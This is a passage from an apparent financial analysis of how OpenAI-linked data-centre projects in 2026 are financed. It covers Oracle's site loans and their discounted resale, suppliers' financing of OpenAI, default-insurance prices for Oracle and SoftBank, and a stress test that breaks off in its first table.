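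The Vantage loans run for four years with two possible one-year extensions, Oninvest reports, so the owner has four to six years to finish the buildings and find new lenders. Some banks want to be repaid sooner. Morgan Stanley leads a group that has lent $15 billion for a Texas campus where Anthropic is to be the tenant. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the group plans to refinance the debt in the bond market as soon as the developer has drawn it.

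The Michigan site is financed without a short-term bank loan. Its total financing is $16.3 billion, about 15 percent of it equity, and a special-purpose company raises the rest in bonds, according to GMT8 Press' *Pacific Investment Management Company intends to sell a portion of the assets* (2026). The bonds run for 19.5 years at an implied 7.5 percent, according to Rallies' *Pimco May Sell Part of Oracle's $14B Data Center Debt*, which comes to about $1 billion of interest a year. In exchange, the owner avoids having to refinance in a bad market, and the bondholders take the construction risk that banks carry elsewhere.

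### Why the banks could not sell the New Mexico loan

Ten months later, in mid-September 2026, the lead banks were still trying to sell the New Mexico debt. They were offering it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, and the sale had stalled, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, which relays the Financial Times. Two months later the expected price was about 85 cents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026).

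| Date | Price per dollar | Value of the $18 billion loan | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 89 to 91 cents | $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion | $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion |
| November 2026 | About 85 cents | $15.3 billion | $2.7 billion |

The September quotes came a few days before news of Oracle's force majeure notice, so the notice cannot explain them. 高 mainly attributes them to Oracle's heavy borrowing and S&P's July downgrade. The banks had agreed the loan when Oracle's rating was a step higher, and a buyer who now wants a better return for the added risk can get it by paying less for the loan. The state's rejection of part of the plans, which was already public, probably also lowered the quotes.

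A hypothetical loan shows how much a delay in repayment can affect a loan's price. The loan pays 7 percent interest and has three years left. A buyer who pays 90 cents on the dollar and is repaid in full and on time earns about 11 percent a year. If repayment takes two years longer, a buyer who wants the same return will pay only 85 cents. The New Mexico price moved by about that much between September and November, but AI shares and bonds were falling generally in those months, so the delay may account for only part of the change.

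In November, loans for the other two sites, in Wisconsin and Shackelford County, still fetched more than 90 cents on the dollar. At least five cents of the New Mexico discount therefore seems to come from that one project, and the rest from Oracle or from the market for such loans.

If 20 banks held equal shares of the loan, each would hold $900 million and would lose $90 million by selling at 90 cents on the dollar, before counting its fees. The four lead banks probably hold more. These are small sums for banks of this size. A bank that keeps the loan and still expects full repayment generally does not have to book that loss, which is a good reason not to sell.

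The larger problem is that banks still holding the old loans can lend less to the next borrowers, who need large loans. SB Energy's plan for its OpenAI buildings implies $120 billion to $140 billion of loans, more than twice what banks lent for New Mexico, Wisconsin and Shackelford County together. 华尔街见闻 reports that Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG have already become more cautious about data-centre loans. Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG also lent to SoftBank for its OpenAI investment.

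Bond buyers have become pickier too. All four high-yield data-centre bond sales between July and late September were at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. One developer sold its bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar even though its tenant, Meta, has an investment-grade rating. None of the borrowers had to withdraw a major deal.

### What the small sales show

ING, a Dutch bank, put 12 data-centre loans worth about $500 million up for auction in November, including $25 million of the New Mexico debt, according to International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026). Sealed bids were due by November 19. Banks usually sell such loans quietly and one at a time, so selling a dozen at once is rare, according to Ehsan's *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (2026). Société Générale was trying to sell about $300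 million of the Wisconsin and Texas debt in the same weeks.

This is limited evidence. Even if the two banks' $800 million consisted entirely of loans to the three projects, it would be only 1.4 percent of the $56 billion that banks lent to them, and most of ING's loans were not to those projects. People familiar with the sales told the Financial Times that the sales were mainly portfolio management, according to Sing Tao Daily. The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections also gave banks a reason to sell quickly, because investors expected tighter rules on data centres.

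People who know the New Mexico loan told The Information that it was well structured and that Oracle would still have to pay rent if the site never got power, according to 华尔街见闻. But Oracle sent its notice to reserve a right to delay payment, so it may read the lease differently. Johnathan Owen, a bond manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, took some comfort from the episode because it suggested that companies like Oracle can avoid paying for sites that do not exist yet, Peck reports. That helps holders of Oracle's own bonds but hurts the site's lenders, who would have been repaid from the rent.

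### Late buildings and expiring loans

Project Jupiter could cost nearly $165 billion, a figure that probably includes chips, and Oracle published new power plans for it in July, according to Zepeda (2026) in *Oracle releases new energy-specific proposals for "Project Jupiter" in Santa Teresa*. In October, crews were working on the campus, but nobody had started building its power plant because state regulators had not yet decided on the air-quality permit, Gentin (2026) reported after a tour of the site in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*. The buildings may therefore be ready well before they have the power to operate.

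Port Washington has a similar problem, though Vantage had finished the frames of two buildings by late September. The local transmission company needs state approval for a new high-voltage line. The company added or replaced 564 documents after regulators accepted its application, so they withdrew the acceptance in August and it had to start again on September 18. 张 sets out three cases from the research firm Aterio in *美国反对浪潮加剧！甲骨文又一巨型数据中心或因“通不了电”搁浅*. The last column assumes that Vantage's four-year loan began in late 2025.

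| Case | First power | Full power | Time from full power until the loan falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | October 2027 | August 2028 | A little over a year |
| Base | December 2027 | October 2028 | About a year |
| Late | June 2028 | April 2029 | About six months |

Oracle had promised to deliver to its customer in the second half of 2027. Aterio thinks the late scenario best fits the regulator's record, since the regulator has extended its review in every comparable case. Vantage could still extend the loan twice, to late 2031, though lenders usually attach conditions to extensions.

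Oracle's credit rating makes the Wisconsin site more expensive to finish. The local utility requires large customers to have a rating of at least A-, and Oracle's is BBB-, so it may have to post $7 billion of collateral to secure the power, according to *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (Stan, 2026). The bank guarantees alone could cost Oracle more than $100 million a year.

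A late building is also harder to refinance. The landlord in the earlier example owes $160 million and collects $25 million a year from Cloud for 15 years. Suppose a new lender wants the yearly rent to be at least 1.4 times the yearly loan payments. If the building opens a year late, a year's interest at 7 percent on the first loan adds $11 million to the debt.

| Building opens | Rate on the new loan | Debt to replace | Most the new lender will offer | Gap |
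|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 7% | $160 million | $163 million | None |
| A year late | 7% | $171 million | $163 million | $9 million |
| On time | 9% | $160 million | $144 million | $16 million |
| A year late | 9% | $171 million | $144 million | $27 million |

In the worst case, the landlord must add $27 million to its initial $40 million or ask the old banks to wait. OpenAI has not missed a payment in any of these rows. The Port Washington loan is $14.75 billion, so a year of interest at 7 percent would be about $1 billion.

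### OpenAI's other suppliers

CoreWeave had signed contracts with OpenAI worth $22.4 billion by September 2025. The Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom orders below are listed as the companies announced them in October 2025, and the Amazon figure is for the contract as extended in 2026.

| Supplier | OpenAI's order | Weight in the supplier's business | Supplier's own debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion of computing | About 40% of contracted revenue in September 2025 | Nearly $9 for each $1 of equity |
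| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | About 45% of contracted revenue at the end of 2025 | Less than a year's earnings before the AI boom |
| Amazon | $138 billion over eight years | About $17 billion a year, or 13% of 2025 cloud sales | Less than a year's earnings before the AI boom |
| Nvidia | No public total | Not published | About $8 billion in January 2026 |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | Not published | About $3 billion at the end of 2025 |
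| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029 | Not published | About $65 billion in November 2025 |

OpenAI accounts for about the same share of contracted revenue at Microsoft and Oracle, but Microsoft is safer because it made more than $100 billion of profit in its 2025 fiscal year and could use spare machines itself. Amazon is safer still, because OpenAI is a smaller part of its business.

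CoreWeave paid $640 million in interest in the second quarter of 2026, Ehsan reports, a rate of about $2.6 billion a year. If OpenAI's contracts run for about five years, they bring in roughly $4.5 billion a year. If OpenAI cut that spending by a third, CoreWeave would lose $1.5 billion a year, nearly 60 percent of its interest bill, and it has no large software business to make up the loss. Finding new customers would reduce the loss, and its other contracts have probably grown since 2025. Even so, CoreWeave's lenders look more exposed to OpenAI than those of any other company in the table.

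The chip makers would mostly lose future orders. Nvidia and AMD could sell chips meant for OpenAI to other buyers, perhaps at a lower price. Broadcom could not easily do the same, because it makes its OpenAI chips to OpenAI's design, but its debt equals only about one year's sales. Nvidia's biggest risk is its guarantee on the Ohio campus.

### When suppliers finance their customer

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker pays $30 million for shares in Lab, and Lab spends all of it on chips that cost $8 million to make. The chip maker reports $30 million of sales and $22 million of profit, and it owns shares worth $30 million. But it has received no new money from anyone and has $8 million less cash than before. If Lab fails, the chip maker writes off the shares, and its real loss is the $8 million it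 spent making the chips.

Under the September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia would have invested its $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. The $30 billion share purchase that replaced it is much closer to an ordinary investment, although OpenAI will presumably still spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips, either directly or through firms such as Oracle.

AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it takes delivery of up to 6 gigawatts of chips, and the later stages also require AMD's share price to reach set levels, the highest being $600. At that price all the warrants would be worth $96 billion. AMD pays no cash, but its other shareholders will own less of the company. The warrants are a discount, much like those SB Energy gave OpenAI, and they have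 the same weakness. In a slump AMD's shares would miss the price targets, and OpenAI would lose part of the discount just when it was short of money.

One can reasonably argue that all this is ordinary vendor finance. Makers of aircraft and telephone equipment have lent to their customers for decades, because they know the product and can judge the buyer. Nvidia's $30 billion is less than 4 percent of the $856 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on computing and infrastructure by 2030. The machines are also in heavy use, and OpenAI's customers will pay it about $35 billion this year.

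The opposite case rests on who funded OpenAI's last big round. Amazon and Nvidia put in $80 billion of the $122 billion, or about two-thirds. Including SoftBank, which is a landlord through SB Energy, the share rises to 90 percent. Investors' money covers more than half of OpenAI's bills in 2026, so some of its suppliers' sales this year would not exist without the suppliers' own cash. Those sales then raise the suppliers' share prices and help everyone in the chain borrow. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to its customers before the telecoms crash of 2000 and lost billions when they failed.

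Based on these numbers, suppliers' money has inflated demand in 2026, though real customers account for a good part of it. Both sides would agree to judge the coming years by whether revenue grows fast enough to replace the suppliers' money, as it was doing until the autumn.

### Who holds the debt in the end

| Holder | What it holds | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Most of the building loans, and loans to SoftBank | The site owners, or SoftBank's shareholders |
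| Private investment firms such as Blue Owl | Ownership stakes in Abilene and New Mexico | Nobody |
| Insurers and pension funds | Long bonds, such as Oracle's and probably the Michigan site's | Oracle's shareholders, or the site owner |
| Japanese savers | SoftBank's yen bonds, including 1 trillion yen sold in September | SoftBank's shareholders |

Apart from the Japanese savers, few of these holders are ordinary households, but pension savers elsewhere own some of the same risk through funds. Their share will probably grow. JPMorgan expects the investment-grade bond market to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centres over the next five years, and high-yield bonds and leveraged loans about $350 billion more, according to 高. Insurers and pension funds are the natural buyers of a bond that runs for nearly 20 years, because their obligations to policyholders and pensioners last as long.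 Pimco planned to sell part of the Michigan debt to other investors.

A bank that sells a loan may still bear some of the loss if the borrower defaults, because private credit funds often borrow from banks to buy loans. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have both begun reviews of how much banks have lent to data centres. Unlike outside investors, regulators can demand each bank's figures.

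Most of the information a careful lender would want is private. News reports name the banks that arranged each loan but rarely say how much each still holds. They don't show how much of the $18 billion the New Mexico owner has drawn, or whether the developers' parent companies have guaranteed anything. The cancellation terms of OpenAI's orders with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are not public. Oracle's New Mexico lease would be the most useful missing document, because it would show whether Oracle has to pay rent on a finished building without power.

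## Reading default insurance, bond and share prices

In early December 2026, insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt cost about $585,000 a year, and the same cover on Oracle's debt cost about $385,000. By the usual rule of thumb, those prices imply a 39 percent chance that SoftBank will default within five years and a 27 percent chance that Oracle will. Both figures are probably well above the real odds, because sellers of this insurance charge more than the loss they expect.

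The prices are more useful for measuring how fast confidence is falling and what the two companies must now pay to borrow. Oracle's shares have dropped much further than the market on days of bad news about OpenAI. But the cost of insuring SpaceX's debt also reached a record in late November, even though SpaceX competes with OpenAI and does not depend on it as a customer. Some of the increase in insurance costs therefore seems to apply to any company that spends heavily on AI.

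### From a price to a chance of default

A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract between two investors about a third party's debt. The buyer, who doesn't have to own any of the debt, pays a yearly premium, quoted in basis points of the insured sum. If the borrower goes bankrupt or misses a debt payment, the seller pays the difference between the debt's face value and what it is then worth. Oracle's CDS stood at 125 basis points in late 2025, according to TechSpot, so insuring $10 million of its debt cost $125,000 a year.

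Suppose that lenders get back 40 cents on the dollar after a default, which is the market's standard assumption. The seller then loses 60 cents for each dollar insured. To break even, the seller must charge the yearly chance of default multiplied by 0.6. Rearranging that gives

yearly chance of default ≈ spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

where the spread is the yearly premium. Oracle's 3.85 percent divided by 0.6 is 6.4 percent a year. Multiplying by five would give 32 percent, but a company can default only once, so the chance of surviving each year has to be compounded. Oracle's chance of lasting five years is e^(−5 × 0.064), or about 73 percent, which leaves 27 percent. SoftBank's 5.85 percent works out at 9.75 percent a year and 39 percent over five years.

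*ORCL* (Coleman, 2026) reports that traders were pricing in a 29 percent chance of an Oracle default within five years, which is close to the rule-of-thumb estimate, and a 53 percent chance within ten. Together, these figures imply a 34 percent chance of default in the second five years if Oracle survives the first five. The higher risk in the later period makes sense, because Oracle will still owe rent on its data centres for years after OpenAI's contract ends.

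The 40 percent recovery rate is a guess, and it changes the answer a good deal.

| Assumed recovery | Oracle, 385 basis points | SoftBank, 585 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 31% |
| 40% | 27% | 39% |
| 60% | 38% | 52% |

For a given premium, a higher recovery rate implies a higher chance of default, because the seller loses less on each default. The usual calculation assumes a recovery of 40 percent. If Oracle went bankrupt, its landlords would claim alongside its bondholders, which could push the recovery below that. In that case, the premium implies a lower chance of default than the usual calculation does, but a larger loss for lenders if Oracle defaults.

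The same method allows comparison with other companies, though the prices are from different dates. *孙正义的保险丝快断了* (袁心玥, 2026) gives the October prices for CoreWeave and for Nissan, the struggling carmaker whose debt was then the second most expensive to insure among Japan's big companies. *What the Bond Market Knows* (Spinel Capital, 2026) gives the April price for Oracle.

| Company | Date in 2026 | CDS (basis points) | Implied chance of default in five years |
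|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | October | Above 1,100 | At least 60% |
| SoftBank | December 5 | About 585 | 39% |
| Oracle | December 4 | 385 | 27% |
| Nissan | October | About 300 | 22% |
| Oracle | April | About 198 | 15% |

### Why the real odds are probably lower

Historically, only a few percent of companies with Oracle's BBB- rating have defaulted within five years. Ratings can be slow to change, and S&P has admitted underestimating how much Oracle would invest, so Oracle's default risk may well be higher than that, as market prices imply. But higher default risk alone doesn't explain the gap between a few percent and 27 percent.

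Part of the price of default insurance is a risk premium. An investor who insures Oracle's debt would have to pay out just when AI companies were doing badly, and so probably when the investor's other holdings were also losing money. Investors therefore charge more than the expected loss. If this premium made up half the price, the implied five-year probability of default would fall to about 15 percent for Oracle and 22 percent for SoftBank. Half is only an illustration, and the true share changes with investors' willingness to take risk. *A Multiplex Network Hawkes Model for Systemic Risk Measurement* (2026), a study of how trouble spreads between companies, also notes that default insurance prices include compensation for risk and for the difficulty of trading the contracts.

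Another part comes from banks that were buying Oracle's CDS to hedge construction loans linked to the company, as Treasury & Risk (2025) reported. Barclays counted about $9.2 billion of trades in the ten weeks to December 5, 2025, up from $410 million in the same weeks of 2024. Banks lent about $56 billion for the New Mexico, Wisconsin and Shackelford County sites. Insuring even a quarter of that would take $14 billion of cover, more than all the trades in those ten weeks. Buying on that scale can push up the price of the CDS without any new information about Oracle.

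Other buyers use Oracle's CDS as a stand-in for wider AI risk. An earlier article in Treasury & Risk (2025) described it as a hedge against a general AI crash. OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies and no publicly traded bonds to insure, so investors worried about OpenAI have to bet against another company.

According to 袁心玥, weekly trading in CDS on AI-related companies, including Oracle and Nvidia, rose from under $2 billion in July 2026 to over $9 billion in September. Thin trading is therefore a weaker reason to discount CDS prices than it was, even if many of the buyers are hedging.

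Bond yields offer a check on CDS prices, because a bond's extra yield over government debt pays investors for the same default risk. On December 4 the yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47 percent, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. US government bonds yielded 4.8 percent for two years and 5.02 percent for ten, so the five-year rate was probably about 4.9 percent. Oracle's bonds therefore yielded about 3.6 percentage points more than government debt, close to the 3.85 points charged for its CDS.

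SoftBank's bonds imply a lower risk of default than its CDS. On the same day as the CDS quote, the yen bonds it sold to Japanese savers in September yielded about 2.36 points more than Japanese government bonds, the widest gap since they were issued, according to 凤凰网's *软银信用风险创2009年以来新高，压垮它的是OpenAI* (2026). By the same formula, that gap implies an 18 percent chance of default over five years, less than half the 39 percent implied by the CDS. The savers who own these bonds mostly hold them to maturity and seldom bargain over the price, while many CDS buyers are professionals who want protection quickly. The right figure is probably between the two, so anyone quoting the 39 percent should also mention the bonds.

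A low bond price can also mislead, because much of the discount may come from higher interest rates rather than expected losses from default. In November 2025, one of Oracle's 30-year bonds traded at 65 cents on the dollar, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). The price had dropped only about 8 percent from its October peak of around 71 cents, so most of the discount was there before the sell-off, presumably because interest rates had risen since Oracle issued the bond.

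### Prices through 2026

The next table shows SoftBank's and Oracle's prices alongside the news. SoftBank's October figure comes from 周子意's *软银信用风险飙至近四年最高！AI融资加剧压力 股价较6月高点腰斩* (2026), and its December CDS price comes from Faisal's *SoftBank's Credit Risk Hits Its Highest Since 2009 as OpenAI Growth Stalls* (2026). Oracle's CDS prices for late November come from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) and 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). A dash means we have no reliable price for that date.

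| Date in 2026 | News | SoftBank | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Worry about Oracle's borrowing | – | Shares down almost 12% in five days |
| April | – | Dollar notes due 2031 sold at 8.25% | CDS near 198 |
| June 26 | OpenAI may delay its listing | – | Shares down about 3% |
| September 14 | AI shares fall worldwide | Shares down as much as 13% | – |
| October 8 | OpenAI's revenue lower than thought | – | Shares down more than 5% |
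| October 19 | SoftBank's borrowing and takeover plans | CDS 432, highest since November 2022; shares about 50% below June high | – |
| November 10 | SoftBank reports a $7 billion quarterly loss | Shares fall | – |
| November 25 | Arm's shares fall overnight | CDS passes 500; shares down 15% | CDS 356, a record |
| End of November | – | – | CDS 371; shares down 47% since January |
| December 4–5 | OpenAI's revenue short of its own outlook | CDS about 585, highest since August 2009; shares about 60% below June high | CDS 385, a record; shares down 9.4% to a three-year low |

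SoftBank's four-year high in October can be explained without any news from OpenAI, though SoftBank sent OpenAI another $10 billion that month. 周子意 attributed the high to SoftBank's AI borrowing and the prospect of a very large acquisition. According to 袁心玥, SoftBank was considering buying Allied Universal, an American security company worth tens of billions of dollars, and one of SoftBank's newest bonds paid 9.75 percent. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, compared SoftBank to a roulette player who used to cover many numbers and now bets only on red or black.

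Oracle's shares adjusted sooner and further than its CDS, which doesn't support the view, often held by investors and repeated by 中财网, that credit prices are usually more reliable when they diverge from share prices. By early February, Oracle's shares had lost more than half their value since September 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Two months later, its CDS was still around the level of the 2008 crisis or lower, and it almost doubled between April and December. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned in January in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets were pricing.

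Higher interest rates on new debt would add relatively little to Oracle's costs. The two-year example in which OpenAI takes a third less capacity assumed that Oracle would borrow an extra $31.5 billion at 8 percent. A rate of 8.47 percent would add about $150 million a year. SoftBank has about $22 billion to refinance in the year to March 2029, and each extra percentage point would add about $220 million a year to an interest bill of more than $6 billion. Its greater risk is that lenders might refuse to refinance the debt at all, and CDS prices cannot be used to predict the point at which they would.

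### OpenAI, or everything in AI?

SoftBank and Oracle have no claim on each other, so if their prices move together, something else must connect them. It could be OpenAI, which both depend on, or a wider loss of confidence in AI that would have hurt them even if OpenAI were doing well. A lender needs to know which, because diversifying away from OpenAI would help in the first case but very little in the second.

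Market moves on days with news about OpenAI give some evidence. The June figures come from 鲍奕龙's *“OpenAI推迟上市”之下* (2026), and the December market figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Oracle | CoreWeave | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Down about 3% | Down about 2% | ServiceNow and Workday, two software companies, up more than 9% |
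| October 8 | Down more than 5% | Down nearly 8% | Nasdaq 100 index down 1.4% |
| December 4 | Down 9.4% | Down sharply | S&P 500 technology sector down 3.8%; whole index down 1.5% |

Oracle fell further than the market on all three days. Its shares had also fallen earlier in the year, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several sales targets. Siebert's *Wall Street Misread the OpenAI Story*, a broker's blog post, put that fall at nearly 8 percent. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 11 percent in Tokyo after the same report, according to *OpenAI-Linked Stocks Slump on Report of Startup Missing Targets*.

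Those comparisons exaggerate OpenAI's role, because Oracle's shares would probably swing more than the average technology share anyway. If Oracle typically moved one and a half times as much as the sector, the sector's fall on December 4 would explain 5.7 points of Oracle's 9.4 percent fall, leaving 3.7 points specific to Oracle. There was also other bad news that day. Nvidia fell 7.8 percent after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts, and US employers cut jobs in November when economists had expected them to add some. Government bond yields fell that day, though, so rising interest rates can't explain the rise in Oracle's yield.

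June 26 looks like the clearest of the three, since OpenAI's suppliers fell while much of the software industry rose. Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, thought the possible delay to OpenAI's listing was the main reason for Oracle's fall. But some loss of faith in AI as a whole would also have lifted software shares and lowered those of data-centre companies, because investors had been selling software for fear that AI would replace the products. Adam Tindle of Raymond James warned that nobody can attribute one day's moves precisely.

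SoftBank's share price on September 14 is even harder to interpret, because two pieces of news would both have pushed it down. Over the weekend, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for the industry to slow the development of more capable models, which was a shock to every AI company. Stanciuc reports that chip shares fell hardest. Sam Altman had also just ruled out an OpenAI listing in 2026.

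A basket of shares tied to OpenAI rose 74 percent in 2025, while a basket tied to Alphabet, the parent of its rival Google, rose 146 percent, according to Fortune (2025). By mid-February 2026 the OpenAI basket had lost 13 percent for the year and the Alphabet basket had gained 22 percent, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. Investors were marking down OpenAI's partners in particular that winter, while they still liked AI.

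The baskets do not cleanly separate companies exposed to OpenAI from those exposed to Google, however. Longport's *Team Google Beats Team OpenAI This Round* lists the members of a similar pair that the hedge fund Coatue reportedly put together. The OpenAI basket holds SoftBank, Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and CoreWeave, while the Google basket includes Broadcom, which is also making custom chips for OpenAI. More importantly, the published comparisons stop in February, months before the falls that took both companies' CDS to their highs. On December 4 Broadcom fell sharply too, which suggests that by then investors were worried about demand from all AI companies, or about Broadcom's business with OpenAI.

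CDS prices appear to reflect a company's debt as well as its exposure to OpenAI. According to *Alphabet vs. Oracle*, OpenAI accounts for about the same share of contracted revenue at Microsoft as at Oracle, yet Microsoft, which has little debt for its size, has a far cheaper CDS. SpaceX, by contrast, might even benefit from a bad quarter at OpenAI, because it has its own AI models and leases computing to Anthropic. But *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default Just Hit Record* (Duprey, 2026) found that its CDS had reached a record alongside Oracle's in late November. CoreWeave, which has heavy debts and depends on OpenAI, costs more to insure than any of them.

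News about OpenAI often seems to determine when prices fall, while how much a company owes seems largely to determine how far its credit suffers. This is a working guess based on one or two companies of each kind. It would fit a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, that the largest cloud companies are all making the same bet at once. The head of the investment firm Fujiwara Capital attributed SoftBank's December high to several causes, including OpenAI's slower growth, its delayed listing and the chance that Democrats would obstruct data-centre building.

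No published study seems to have separated the two causes for the 2026 sell-off, although a method exists. *A Multiplex Network Hawkes Model* uses CDS prices for 99 North American and European companies from 2004 to 2022 and marks the days when a company's price jumped by more than it had on 99 percent of other days. It then estimates how much one company's jump raises the chance of a jump at another through various kinds of connection. The jumps clustered around the 2008 crisis and the start of the pandemic. Companies were all in trouble at once in those periods, which makes it hardest to tell whether trouble spread from one to another. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in counts of defaults. The CDS study's data end before ChatGPT affected these companies' borrowing, and its sample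 excludes SoftBank, which is Japanese.

Better statistics would not always separate the two explanations, because investors treat sales at OpenAI, the best-known AI company, as a sign of demand for AI. A bad report from OpenAI can therefore cause a general fall, making both explanations true. They could be told apart only if OpenAI's customers moved to rivals and investors believed it, in which case Alphabet's partners should hold up while OpenAI's partners fall.

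### Losses and loan terms that prices leave out

A CDS price is a rate per dollar insured, so it doesn't show how much debt is at stake. A company with $1 billion of debt could have the same 385 basis point spread as Oracle, which has $135 billion of borrowings. Insuring all of Oracle's borrowings at that rate would cost about $5.2 billion a year, assuming sellers would offer that much cover. If Oracle defaulted and lenders recovered 40 percent, they would lose $81 billion. The formula already assumes a 40 percent recovery, so the price can't be used to confirm that figure.

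Oracle's CDS covers Oracle's own debt, not the $288 billion of leases that had not begun in August or the $77 billion that the owners of its OpenAI sites owe or can still borrow. Suppose a bank holds $900 million of the New Mexico loan and buys the same amount of Oracle CDS for about $35 million a year. If Oracle lawfully withholds rent because the site has no power, the loan may go unpaid while Oracle keeps paying its bondholders. The bank would then lose money on the loan and collect nothing on the CDS. The loan's own price, which fell to about 85 cents on the dollar in November, is a better guide to that risk.

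SoftBank's CDS prices have a similar limitation. If a fall in OpenAI's value forced SoftBank to find cash for its OpenAI-linked loan, and it paid, there would be no default and CDS buyers would receive no payout. The banks that wrote the loan's private terms know how large a fall that would take, and some of them probably trade SoftBank's debt, but the price combines their conclusions with everyone else's fears.

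Much of the other borrowing has no public price. The BIS warned in March that a shock could spread if the companies behind AI data-centre projects failed to refinance or lenders called on guarantees. Someone watching only Oracle's and SoftBank's prices might not learn of such a failure until a guarantor disclosed that it had to pay.

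## Adding the links together in a stress test

If OpenAI could raise no new money from January 2027 and had to halve its computing orders, Oracle, CoreWeave and SB Energy would lose between $20 billion and $54 billion of income over two years, and Oracle would bear almost 90 percent of the loss. SoftBank would mark down its OpenAI stake by about $66 billion. SoftBank and Oracle could still pay their bills, as long as lenders kept refinancing their loans.

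The range is wide because nobody knows whether other customers would rent the machines that OpenAI gave up. If rivals took them, SoftBank's and Oracle's shareholders would bear most of the losses. If demand for AI dropped everywhere, Arm's shares would fall too, and banks and funds would have trouble with many borrowers at once.

### How a loss travels

A fall in OpenAI's valuation reduces the value of SoftBank's shares in the company, even if OpenAI pays every bill. SoftBank has little evidence of what those shares are worth between funding rounds, so a loss can take months to appear in its accounts. SoftBank also has some room under its own debt limit. Its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) was about 17.7 percent after October's payment to OpenAI, against a limit of 25 percent.

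If OpenAI misses or reduces payments, Oracle, CoreWeave and SB Energy lose income through their contracts with it. OpenAI probably has enough cash for 2027, which gives these suppliers time to look for other tenants. Most of the landlords lease to Oracle rather than to OpenAI, so they lose rent only if Oracle cannot pay or finds a lawful reason not to.

SoftBank's OpenAI-linked loan and its margin loan on Arm shares could lead to collateral calls and forced sales. Spare cash and any unpledged Arm shares would slow this down, but selling Arm shares would make the problem worse by lowering their price. If OpenAI lost 40 percent of its value and Arm lost half, SoftBank would have to sell about $14 billion of assets and repay debt to bring its loan-to-value ratio back to 25 percent. If those sales pushed Arm's price down another 10 percent, it would have to sell almost $19 billion.

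Lenders can also withdraw from borrowers who have no contract with OpenAI or with each other. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, four of the five banks that arranged SoftBank's bridge loan in March 2026, also arranged building loans for Oracle's sites. SoftBank has repaid that loan, but it will need banks again. Suppose a bank will hold at most $5 billion of AI loans, already holds that much, and expects to sell $3 billion of them to make room for new ones. If nobody buys at a fair price, it cannot make the $3 billion of new loans, even though every borrower is still paying.

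Long maturities slow this channel. The Michigan site is financed with 19.5-year bonds, for example, so its owner can ignore a bad year in the loan market. But SoftBank has a large amount to refinance in the year to March 2029, and the owners of the New Mexico, Wisconsin and Texas sites must replace their construction loans within a few years.

### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, OpenAI's valuation falls 40 percent from $852 billion, and OpenAI pays every supplier in full. In the second, OpenAI cuts its orders by a third for two years, and its valuation falls 20 percent because investors expect slower growth.

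In the last scenario, OpenAI cannot raise new money, so its spending depends on its sales. If revenue were $75 billion in 2027, which is below OpenAI's forecast but well above November's rate, and grew 50 percent a year after that, OpenAI would have $55 billion left at the end of 2027 and take in about $534 billion over the next three years. It could spend $589 billion in those three years, while its plans imply $893 billion. At least $630 billion of the plan is for computing, so if OpenAI protected all its other spending, it would have to cut computing by nearly half.

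If sales met OpenAI's own forecast, the gap would be about $110 billion and the cut about 17 percent, so losing access to investors would be much less dangerous. The scenario assumes the larger cut, rounded to 50 percent, and a 60 percent fall in valuation.

These are the other assumptions:

- SoftBank's figures are those of September 30, 2026, plus the October payment. It puts no more money into OpenAI.
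- Lenders demand repayment of the OpenAI-linked loan if the valuation falls by 40 percent or more. The real trigger is private.
- Oracle's losses cover June 2027 to May 2029, use the same method as the earlier Oracle example, and leave its sales to other customers growing as planned.
- At the low end of each range, other customers rent all the spare capacity at two-thirds of OpenAI's price. At the high end, it stays empty.
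- OpenAI cuts its payments to CoreWeave, about $4.5 billion a year, and its rent to SB Energy at Milam County, about $1.8 billion a year, by the same fraction as its payments to Oracle. Milam County is open by then.
- When OpenAI cannot raise money, lenders charge site owners 9 percent instead of 7 percent.
- Bank loans for the New Mexico, Wisconsin and Shackelford County sites trade at 85 cents on the dollar after the cut in orders, and at 75 cents when OpenAI cannot raise money.

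| Who, and what they lose | Valuation falls 40% | Orders cut by a third | No new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank: loss on its OpenAI stake | $43.8 billion | $21.9 billion | $65.8 billion |
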